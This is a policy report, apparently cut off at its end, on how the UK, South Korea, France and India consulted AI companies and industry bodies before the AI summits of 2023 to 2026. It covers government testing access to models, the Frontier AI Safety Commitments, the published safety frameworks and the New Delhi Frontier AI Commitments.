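An advantage of roundtables was that customers and smaller firms could raise subjects that a developer has little reason to put in its policy, such as what buyers need to know about a model. Some of the direct talks are also harder to trace than techUK's roundtable. A public register lists the organisations that met Donelan on 17 October, but it covers only ministers, so it omits the talks that Clifford and Black, who were not ministers, held with developers.

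Outsiders cannot tell from a company's policy, however detailed, whether the company follows it. To find out, they have to examine its models.

### The testing agreement of 2 November

On the second day of the summit, Sunak chaired a session on safety testing with leaders representing nine other countries and the EU. According to Clifford, the government invited nine developers. They included the seven companies that had published policies, which had all earlier made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Officials added the French company Mistral, partly because it favoured open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. China took part in other sessions that day but not this one. Clifford explained that the session concerned security cooperation between like-minded governments and the companies operating in their countries, and that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside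 China.

Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments in testing: companies do not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and they are under pressure to release products quickly. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no significant competitor. Clifford expected the pressure to be much greater for OpenAI's next model, since a company cannot sell a model to consumers while still testing it.

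The outcome was a statement by the chair, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for critical risks to national security, safety and society. Developers accepted responsibility for testing their own models, and governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place before and after release. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, develop shared methods and share results when it was safe. No company promised to give a specific model to a named institute by a set date.

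British officials sometimes made the agreement sound firmer than its text. In the chair's summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next models before release. AISI later used the milder phrase "collaborate on safety evaluations", which is closer to the text. When an MP asked about access to the models, Clifford called the arrangement a "non-binding agreement" and said that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

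In November 2023, the government was still negotiating separate contracts with three laboratories to set the practical terms. Clifford called the contracts very complex because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The institute would receive "logging-free access", so that developers could not use its test questions in future versions of a model. It did not ask for the models' weights. Its principle was to test each model in at least the form the public would get, which meant using a chatbot if the company offered only a chatbot, and the full model if the company intended to release it openly. Officials can learn from such tests what an ordinary user could do with a model, but they learn less about what someone who stole a copy could do.

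### Access to models since the summit

AISI was slow to get access to companies' models at first, *Politico* reported in April 2024, but its access later improved. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, lists "priority access to top models" among its resources. In 2026 the Washington think tank CEPA wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently reached agreements with the institute and had shared models with it before release.

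The clearest example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after the announcement. This let outside security experts read a government's assessment of a model they could not use.

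Five months later Anthropic did not give the institute a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) said more strongly that the company had "declined to submit" its latest model. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment from the trade publication ITPro, so its reasons are unclear. A government spokesperson did not criticise the company and noted that AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

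The American government has also become more involved. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, having already renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June the government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which cut off foreign users, The Next Web reported. Most of the developers at the Bletchley session are American, so the UK institute's access can now depend on US government decisions as well as the companies' goodwill.

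## Consultations before Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, less than seven months after Bletchley Park. The UK, which co-hosted it with South Korea, again used techUK to hear from a wide range of companies. Separately, 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by the opening day. They had to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, which gave officials a new reason to meet them.

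### techUK's event of 14 May 2024

A week before the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan addressed more than 50 senior representatives of techUK's member companies. This time there is a public account of the discussion, in which techUK (2024) described who sat on the panel, what the minister said and which subjects members raised, but did not name the companies.

Donelan said she wanted the discussion to shape the government's approach to Seoul. She also told members that the summit would add innovation and inclusion to its focus on safety, so officials had already chosen the themes. With seven days left, members could probably influence little beyond what British ministers said in Seoul.

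Four people then joined Donelan on stage: Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy; Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute; Helen Margetts, who ran the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute; and Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive. Nobody on the panel worked for an AI developer. The 2024 event gave techUK's members the chance to hear in person from Shah, whose academy had held its own roundtable in 2023. Participants at that roundtable criticised the Bletchley summit's focus on speculative risks.

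The panel discussed how well countries were cooperating on AI safety, how to include more people in making AI policy, and where AI safety overlaps with cybersecurity. Speakers also suggested that other countries could set up institutes like the UK's AI Safety Institute, each with its own speciality. Specialisation would keep several governments from paying for the same tests, but it would work only if they trusted each other's results and developers gave each institute access to their models.

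Members then asked whether the government would showcase good practice by businesses, how it would build consumer trust, and how regulation could encourage innovation. They also asked, as customers of AI developers, how companies could be confident in the AI systems they were deploying. In September 2023, techUK's members had similarly asked for developers to explain how they trained and tested their models.

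Members mainly asked to extend the discussion beyond the safety of advanced models to cross-border problems, such as mutual recognition of standards and regulatory regimes. Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country accepts a test or certificate from another, so a company that sells in both needs only one. This would save money for a British software firm with foreign customers. It would have done less for frontier AI in May 2024, because few countries had binding rules on such models for others to recognise.

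A week later, the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration called for "interoperability" between their AI governance systems, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. Interoperability is a looser aim, since two countries' rules can work together without either country accepting the other's approvals. techUK's members may have welcomed the wording, but they probably did not cause it, because ten countries and the EU had to agree on the declaration.

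techUK's account of the event does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although it does list the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley among the announcements to expect in Seoul. Donelan may not have been free to discuss the commitments before the companies and governments announced them. In any case, most of techUK's members had no part in them.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

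Samsung and the internet company Naver, both South Korean, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. On the second day, they were among 14 companies, including Google and IBM, that agreed to the Seoul AI Business Pledge, according to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*.

In the business pledge, fourteen companies promised to continue research on responsible AI, minimise risks and enable "robust evaluations of capabilities and safety". They also promised to use AI to help socially vulnerable people, but did not say how. These promises are more general than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken them. The companies almost certainly discussed the joint statement before agreeing to it, but it is unclear from the list of names whether they or officials wrote it.

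### Where the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May, so the companies must have accepted the wording before the summit began. It is unclear who proposed which sentence, but much of the content came from industry. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and a company published the first one that September.

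Three developers therefore helped to set the standard for the other 13 signatories by acting first. This is a form of industry influence, since the three had to change little to comply. But officials also chose to spread one of the more demanding practices at the time. They asked companies to decide in advance when they would stop, rather than just describe their current precautions, as most developers had done in the safety policies they published before Bletchley.

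Signatories also promised to follow a list of "current best practices", which overlaps heavily with the nine areas in Donelan's 2023 request for safety policies. Two of the nine areas, checks on training data and monitoring for misuse, are missing from the list. Independent reviewers had found weaknesses in both areas in 2023, so companies may have resisted including them, or officials may have dropped them for brevity.

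### Who signed

The UK government's list of original signatories included all nine developers invited to the Bletchley session on safety testing: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed even though China did not sign the Seoul Declaration. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates.

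Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### What the companies promised

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. The text groups eight commitments under three headings: managing risk, accountability, and openness to outsiders.

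Under the commitments on managing risk, a company first assesses the risks of a frontier model, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It then explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it must not develop or release the model.

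One threshold in G42's framework, which METR quotes, covers a model that could enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. A company with such a threshold would test whether its model gave a novice that much help. If it did, the company could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who could use it, and protect the weights from theft. The company would then judge the remaining risk, and would have to hold the model back if it concluded that users could easily get round the refusals.

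The company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". It must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. These conditions would allow outsiders to criticise the company's decisions, but nobody outside the company can overrule them.

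Under the remaining commitments, companies assign roles and resources for safety, report publicly on how they are keeping their promises, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should still share more detail with governments. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it tells the public what changed and why.

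When Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary promises were enough, the department said that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments "a historic first". "Historic first" was a reasonable description because no earlier international promises had committed so many developers to hold back a dangerous model, but whether the promises were enough depended on what companies did next.

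### Which companies published a framework

According to METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework by early 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. Magic, a later signatory, had also published one. Nvidia had done so by December 2025, bringing the total to twelve of the 20 signatories. The table uses the December version of the list.

| What the company had published | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
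|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related documents only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its customers' devices. METR did not count either as a framework for managing severe risks.

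*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025. Five companies from elsewhere had not published one either. The signatories had all promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, whether or not they had a frontier model. Some may have felt they had nothing to write about, because the commitments apply only to frontier models and not every signatory had built one, but the promise makes that a weak excuse. It is weaker still for Mistral and Zhipu, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ranks among the nine leading AI companies.

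Five of the seven signatories covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published a framework by June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not. The index describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These descriptions are less reliable than the record of publication because they rely partly on companies' answers to the institute's survey, and outsiders have few ways to check whether staff follow a framework.

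The institute has strong views, and one of its indicators is whether companies endorse a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A reader who disagrees with that call can discount the overall grades, but whether Mistral has published a framework is a matter of fact.

### What the frameworks contain

In its December 2025 comparison of the twelve published frameworks, METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine and for halting its development in eight. Only six contained both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. On METR's reading, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories therefore had company policies covering both parts of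 the strongest promise, which was not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not control.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the same twelve companies' frameworks in more detail. They worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

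Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment appeared in a document and could not tell whether the company carried it out, so these low scores do not mean that companies had kept only a fifth of their promises. They also measured the frameworks against a demanding model of risk management, which one of the researchers had helped to develop, and acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

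Some of the detailed results relate more closely to the promises made in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no method for measuring severity. Most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when they described major steps like pausing development. The frameworks often did not specify who had the final decision. A company can fully comply with such a policy and still release almost any model.

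Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. Under the Seoul text, companies may revise their approach but must give reasons, so an unexplained revision falls short of the promise even if the new policy is sensible.

More companies backed away from their commitments in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors did. These were four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both kinds of halting condition. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

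The companies reason that a developer that stops alone may lose customers without making the world safer, because a less careful competitor can continue. But the Seoul text makes no exception for competition. The promise not to release a model with uncontrolled risks was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt a company's business. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

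Governments have started to write parts of the system into law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, as Stelling and colleagues explain, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have given the office a framework that the public cannot read. That would satisfy the code but not Mistral's promise in Seoul.

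The new laws also make it harder to credit the Seoul summit with everything companies have published since. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, but its deadline is a good explanation for the seven frameworks that other original signatories had published by early 2025. Later revisions, including the fuller versions that several companies published in 2026 as American and European deadlines approached, were probably due more to the laws than to the summit.

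### Preparations for Paris

France organised its preparations for the February 2025 summit around five subjects: the future of work, trustworthy AI, AI in the public interest, innovation and culture, and global governance. More than 800 people from five continents contributed to working groups in the months beforehand, according to techUK's *AI Safety and Security* (2024), which the association updated after the summit. techUK did not say how many of them worked for companies. The organisers also selected 50 projects from around the world that used AI for sustainable development.

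Working groups that meet over several months give participants time to see a draft and respond to it, an advantage over a single roundtable a week before the summit. They also take more of each participant's time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. Trustworthy AI was the only one of the five subjects that corresponded closely to the risks that had dominated the Bletchley summit.

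In the UK, consultation on the Paris summit began late and lasted an hour. techUK (2025) briefed its members on 30 January about the topics it expected the summit to cover. On 4 February, six days before the summit's main sessions, it held a webinar with the DSIT officials leading the British delegation. techUK told members that the officials would explain the government's messages and take questions and feedback on the issues and outcomes industry wanted to highlight. The hour also had to include a presentation by the AI Fringe, which was planning public events in London during the summit.

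techUK later wrote that the webinar had included a question and feedback session, "ensuring the UK tech industry's perspectives were heard". It had used the same phrase in the invitation, so the later account confirms that the session took place but adds nothing about what members said. Six days before a summit, officials could still have used members' comments in briefings for ministers. They had little time to raise a new proposal with France and the many other governments involved.

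British companies had another chance to talk to officials in Paris, where techUK supported an event at the British Embassy on cooperation between the UK and France. It included roundtables on the use of AI in finance and professional services, life sciences and telecommunications. The aim, according to techUK's *AI Action Summit* (2025), was to find opportunities for adopting AI. This subject suited most of techUK's members better than frontier safety had.

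### The San Francisco conference

The UK had dealt with the Seoul promises at a separate conference, held over a day and a half in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. AISI organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and called it a "Road to France" event. The United States hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November.

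The talks were meant to help companies write their frameworks before the Paris deadline. Peter Kyle, who had succeeded Donelan as technology secretary, said in the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) that the talks would show companies which parts of their safety plans to strengthen and how. Many of them needed the help, as METR had found only three frontier safety policies to study when it first compared them in August 2024.

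Attendance was by invitation, with about 100 places. In reply to a question about how guests were chosen, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) said that the main audience was employees of signatory companies who were working on the commitments, including technical staff. Researchers in related fields, such as experts in modelling risk, were the secondary audience. Others could apply by email, and the organisers would judge them by the same criteria. These criteria strongly favoured people who understood how to test a model or secure its weights over consumer groups, trade unions and businesses that buy AI.

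Guests paid their own expenses. DSIT was willing to consider helping individual researchers who could not otherwise afford to travel, but not employees of private companies. It planned to send only a few AISI staff, so most attendees would have been from companies and research organisations.

The same request had asked for the names of the people invited "and/or the organisations they will represent". DSIT refused to release individuals' names because they were personal data, and it did not list the organisations either. The public therefore knows less about who was invited to San Francisco than about the guest list for techUK's roundtable in October 2023. A minister attended that roundtable, so DSIT published the organisations' names in its register of meetings.

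The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its request for papers in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), so the topics the organisers wanted to discuss are public. AISI invited signatories to present a current or draft framework, or part of one, for comment. Other topics followed the Seoul text almost commitment by commitment: how to test models, where to set thresholds, which security measures a given model needs, how to organise responsibility inside a company, and what to tell the public and what to tell only the government. AISI also asked what was holding back companies that had not yet produced a framework and what support would help them.

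AISI said it intended to publish lightly edited proceedings with most of the papers, but it is unclear whether it did. If it did not, outsiders cannot compare the drafts companies presented in November with the frameworks they published by February, or see which suggestions the companies accepted.

Developers have good reasons to compare drafts. A company that has never written a threshold for biological risk can learn from one that has, and technical staff can discuss a failed safeguard more freely in private. The later results suggest that companies still had plenty to learn from each other. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. However, companies that compare drafts can also discover how little their competitors are promising and decide to promise no more themselves.

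At the San Francisco conference, officials asked signatories how they were carrying out promises they had already made, with a deadline less than three months away. At techUK's events before Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, officials had asked members what they wanted from a summit, and members could answer without taking on any obligation. In its request for papers for the conference, AISI also asked companies and researchers who should set the thresholds for intolerable risk, and why. The companies had kept that power for themselves in Seoul.

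## Consultations before New Delhi, 2026

India co-chaired the Paris summit and announced on its last day, 11 February 2025, that it would host the next one. On 2 June, more than eight months before the New Delhi summit, the Government of India (2025) invited people to a week of online meetings that would "inform the themes, deliberations, and outcomes of the Summit". The summit's website still listed the themes as "TBA". In 2023 the UK had published its objectives before its official events started, so the companies at India's first meetings had more room to influence what the summit would cover than techUK's members had.

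India then settled on seven themes: human capital (mostly skills and jobs), inclusion, resilience, science, access to AI resources, social good, and safe and trusted AI. Only the last is mainly about risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a shift in focus over four summits, from existential risk at Bletchley Park to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi.

### The online consultations of June 2025

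India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held the online meetings on 6–8 June, with separate sessions for international organisations, industry, start-ups, academia and civil society. It also published a list of attendees. In 2023, the UK had disclosed its guests only through a register of ministers' meetings.

AI developers, other companies, law and lobbying firms, and trade bodies took part in the industry session. The trade bodies included Nasscom, India's main technology association, and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other organisations. The Confederation of Indian Industry and FICCI, which represent businesses of every kind, also took part, as did the internet companies' association IAMAI and two US–India business councils.

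Some companies could be heard more than once. Amazon's cloud business, for example, belongs to BSA, and Amazon also appears on the list for the civil society session, perhaps because someone registered in the wrong category or chose the session that suited their schedule. Counting the names would therefore overstate how many civil society groups took part. The list also has duplicates and other errors, so it is a better guide to which kinds of organisation attended than to how many.

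Law and lobbying firms are harder to interpret because a list of organisations does not show why they attended. A lawyer may attend a consultation to speak for a client, to report back to several clients or to find new ones.

Individuals could send their views through MyGov, the Indian government's website for public participation. The site received over 600 responses from citizens, according to AI Spectrum India. That is very few for a country of more than a billion people. The ministry also counted more than 500 organisations in its consultations and held sessions in cities such as Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris.

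On 25 June the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and a United Nations office for digital technology also ran a closed-door dialogue during the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting. People from civil society, universities and industry discussed how to make the summit inclusive, according to the Centre's *Aspirations for the India AI Impact Summit* (2025).

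### The open call for pre-summit events

After the June meetings, India mostly left others to organise the discussion. The Government of India invited organisations anywhere in the world to propose official pre-summit events. Governments, universities, international bodies, companies, non-profits, think tanks and trade associations could apply, alone or together. They could choose almost any format, from a roundtable to a hackathon, but could not hold an event entirely online. Events had to take place between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026.

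Successful applicants could use the summit's branding and received publicity as part of its global programme. According to the call, they could also play "an active role in shaping the Summit's deliberations and outcomes". Organisers had much more freedom than in 2023, when the UK chose a handful of partners. In India, they volunteered, proposed the subject and drew up the guest list, and the government decided whether to approve their plans. The rule against online events favoured organisations that could pay for a venue, although a university could use its own.

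Shortly before the summit, AI Spectrum India reported over 1,300 proposals and more than 500 completed events. Northeast Herald gave the same figures in a report that quoted a government statement. It is unclear how many of the remaining proposals officials rejected and how many their organisers dropped. For comparison, the UK counted 24 events before the Bletchley Park summit.

Five hundred events in under six months is nearly three a day. The officials drafting the summit's texts could not have studied the results of them all, so an event's timing and which officials attended are better evidence of its influence than its official label.

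Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, held a two-day dialogue with the Ministry of External Affairs on 10 and 11 December 2025. Over 200 people attended the closed sessions and more than 1,200 attended the public ones. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025), the organisers hoped to contribute to the "zero drafts", or first versions, of what the summit's working groups would produce.

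Other consultations came late. National Law University (NLU) Delhi and CyberPeace, an Indian non-profit, held a closed roundtable on law and responsible AI on 30 January, one day before the period for events ended. NLU Delhi promised a white paper with recommendations for the government in its *Official Pre-Summit Round Table under the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Because the summit was less than three weeks away, the paper was more likely to be useful for India's domestic policy than for the summit.

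MeitY also published a collection of reflections from around 60 industry experts. It released the collection at a briefing where its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, announced that all seven working groups had finished their deliberations, according to Construction World's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Draws Strong Global Participation*. The experts may have given officials their views earlier, but the published collection came too late to inform the groups.

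Official events also took place abroad. On 13 November the Tony Blair Institute held a closed-door roundtable in London for around 20 leaders from government, industry, academia and philanthropy. The Government of India wrote in its list of events that the session had "strengthened alignment on shared priorities", including ethical innovation and global safety. This description does not show whether the participants disagreed about anything.

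Despite the open call, people in the media, entertainment and gaming industries complained in January 2026 that the summit had excluded their sectors, according to Storyboard18's *Media, Entertainment and Gaming sectors kept out of India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). They could have applied to run a pre-summit event, but that would not have given them a place on the main agenda.

### Events held by BSA, Nasscom and Oxford

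The Business Software Alliance (BSA), Nasscom and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, all held official events. The subjects and guests depended heavily on the organiser. BSA described its forum in *Enabling India's Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), and Nasscom's partner, the Future of Privacy Forum, published the programme of their event as *Building Safe Spaces for AI Impact*. The table lists the companies that the organisers named as speakers or participants.

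| Organiser | Date | Access | Main subjects | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | By 5 October 2025 | Closed | Governance and safety; inclusion; work | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| BSA | 6 November 2025 | Registration | AI in the public sector; skills | Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Autodesk, Cisco, IBM, Kyndryl, SAP, Zoom |
| Nasscom | 20 January 2026 | Invitation only | Testing AI in sandboxes | Coforge, Dynamo AI, Palo Alto Networks, PayPal |

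#### The BSA forum

BSA held its forum at a New Delhi hotel "in collaboration with MeitY". The ministry provided two of the main speakers: Krishnan, who was to close the event, and Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission. BSA's chief executive was to speak by video, and senior managers from Autodesk and IBM in person.

Each of the two panels lasted about an hour and a quarter. The first was about how AI could make public services more efficient, and the second was about training workers, from office staff to data scientists and executives. BSA tied the panels to two of the summit's existing themes, social good and human capital. Six of the eight panellists worked for companies. The other two came from the education ministry and the National Informatics Centre, which builds computer systems for the Indian government.

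Several of the companies sell to governments, so the discussion of public-sector adoption concerned their own market. The panellist from Amazon Web Services led the team that designs systems for Indian government customers. Of the nine AI developers that the UK invited to its 2023 session on safety testing, only Amazon was on BSA's programme, and it sent an expert in deploying AI.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) scheduled the launch of its recommendations for India for 2:55pm, five minutes before the first panel. Panellists could explain the recommendations or add to them, but BSA was using the forum to present a position it had already agreed. Officials who wanted to know where BSA's members disagreed would have had to ask informally, perhaps over the dinner and drinks that followed.

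BSA launched a second, global set of recommendations at the summit in February. Krishnan took part again, along with an American under secretary of commerce and IBM's chief legal officer. CIO&Leader's *Enterprise Software Leaders Lead AI Adoption Discussion at AI Impact Summit* (2026), which reads like a press release, lists the subjects as retraining workers, computing infrastructure, good data, and rules that let data systems work together. It does not mention the dangers of advanced models. BSA also thanked Krishnan for his part in India's "balanced approach to AI governance".

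BSA worked with the law firm Ikigai Law on the November forum, and a partner at the firm was to moderate the panel on skills. Five months earlier, the firm had helped run a consultation for UNESCO and the IndiaAI Mission on how prepared India was to adopt AI responsibly. More than 200 people from government, universities and industry attended, according to Digital Terminal's *IndiaAI Mission Gains Momentum at UNESCO–MeitY Stakeholder Meet* (2025). There is nothing improper about a law firm doing both jobs, but it means that the people who help officials consult industry may also help industry prepare its case.

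#### The Nasscom event on sandboxes

Nasscom held its event on sandboxes with the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Sandboxes let companies try out a new system under controlled conditions. In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority sets the conditions and watches the results. For example, a bank might test an AI system for approving loans on a limited number of customers while the regulator checks for unfair refusals. In a private sandbox, a company runs such tests itself.

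Regulators had a much larger part in this programme than in BSA's. A speaker from India's securities regulator was to open the event, and the panels included officials from the Reserve Bank of India, Singapore's digital regulator, the Brazilian data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Krishnan was to close the evening in conversation with the two organisers. The event was not open to the public, and the publicly available programme lists only who was expected to speak.

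Nasscom and its partner called for "innovation-first" governance. A sandbox suits that aim because a company can start testing before a regulator has written permanent rules. The testing can also reveal harm early. But a sandbox works best for a particular product with a limited number of users. If a bank's loan system fails in a sandbox, the bank can withdraw it. A regulator would learn much less from the same test about whether the underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack, because the bank's customers are unlikely to try that.

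#### The Oxford meeting on science and safety

Frontier model developers were better represented at the Oxford Martin meeting. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs, and Google DeepMind sent its head of AI for science. The other guests included the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and staff from the UK's AI Security Institute. Singh of MeitY also attended, so the ministry heard directly from the companies about both safety and adoption.

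The first of three panels was on international governance and safety. Participants wanted to balance innovation with accountability, and asked for global institutions that would consider problems often overlooked elsewhere, such as caste bias. The other panels covered AI for social good and the future of work. In a separate speech, DeepMind's representative warned that AI that speeds up scientific discovery can also be used for harm.

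The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative named many of the guests in its read-out but did not say who expressed which views in the panels. It recorded no proposal for a specific safety test or a limit on dangerous models, though participants may have discussed some in private. The organisers said the findings would inform work on the summit's outputs. They also met Singh and the scientific adviser separately, and had informal dinners with business people, members of parliament and academics.

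### The working group on safe and trusted AI

India set up a working group for each of the summit's seven themes, chaired by an Indian and one or more foreign partners. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, and Japan provided a co-chair. Ravindran had also attended the Oxford meeting.

The working group held an official event in Chennai on 11 December 2025. *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), published by the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), set out two questions: whether countries, particularly in the Global South, needed a shared collection of tools for AI safety, and how governments could turn general principles for AI into practical rules.

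The organisers planned a public panel and a closed roundtable on each question. In the morning, the panel covered the shared collection while about 20 people discussed governance at the roundtable. In the afternoon, the panel covered governance and the roundtable covered the shared collection. The public could therefore hear about both subjects but could not attend the roundtables, which were the sessions most likely to have dealt with the details.

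The provisional list of panellists included Microsoft, Anthropic, the Indian technology companies Infosys and Wipro, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. It also included the UK's AI Security Institute, universities and civil society researchers. The organisers had not confirmed all the panellists and did not name the people invited to the closed roundtables.

By February the idea of a shared collection had become the Trusted AI Commons, which is meant to be an open library of tests, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias. A government without its own safety institute could use a shared test to check a system it was about to buy. CPPR's *India AI Summit* (2026), a commentary from an Indian policy research centre, calls the Commons the group's most substantive outcome. India will host a small secretariat, and a steering group is due to meet twice a year.

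By February, UNICEF and twenty-two countries, including Brazil, France, Japan and the UK, had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, but the United States had not. Nobody has to use the tools or act on the results. The companies in Chennai had good reason to support a project that would offer them free tests and impose no duties. The idea may not have been theirs, though, because the organisers had put it on the agenda, as the "AI Safety Commons", before anyone arrived.

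### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

On 19 February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies concerning how people use AI and how well it works in different languages. Some reports call them the Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

#### What the companies promised

The first promise is to improve the evidence on how people use AI. *The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by The Asia Group, a consultancy that advises businesses, reports that companies agreed to develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the world economy and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw said the information would support policy on subjects such as jobs.

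A developer can keep this promise by sorting users' conversations by task, removing anything that identifies a person, and publishing the totals. A labour ministry might then see that accountants in its country had begun to use AI for work that trainees used to do. Governments cannot easily collect such data themselves. However, unless companies agree on common categories, each will decide what to count. Companies also have little reason to publish figures that make their products look harmful or unpopular.

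The second promise is to improve how companies test AI across languages, cultures and local conditions. A model that gives sound medical advice in English may give worse advice in Marathi, and a developer that tests only in English will not notice. Such tests can also reveal risks of misuse, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests in one language might answer them in another. But companies can keep the promise without testing for dangerous abilities.

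The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. AI organisations use its reporting framework to publish voluntary accounts of how they manage risk. Brookings, an American think tank, recommended stronger checks on the information these organisations submit, so a company's report is not independent proof that it has kept its promises.

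#### Who signed

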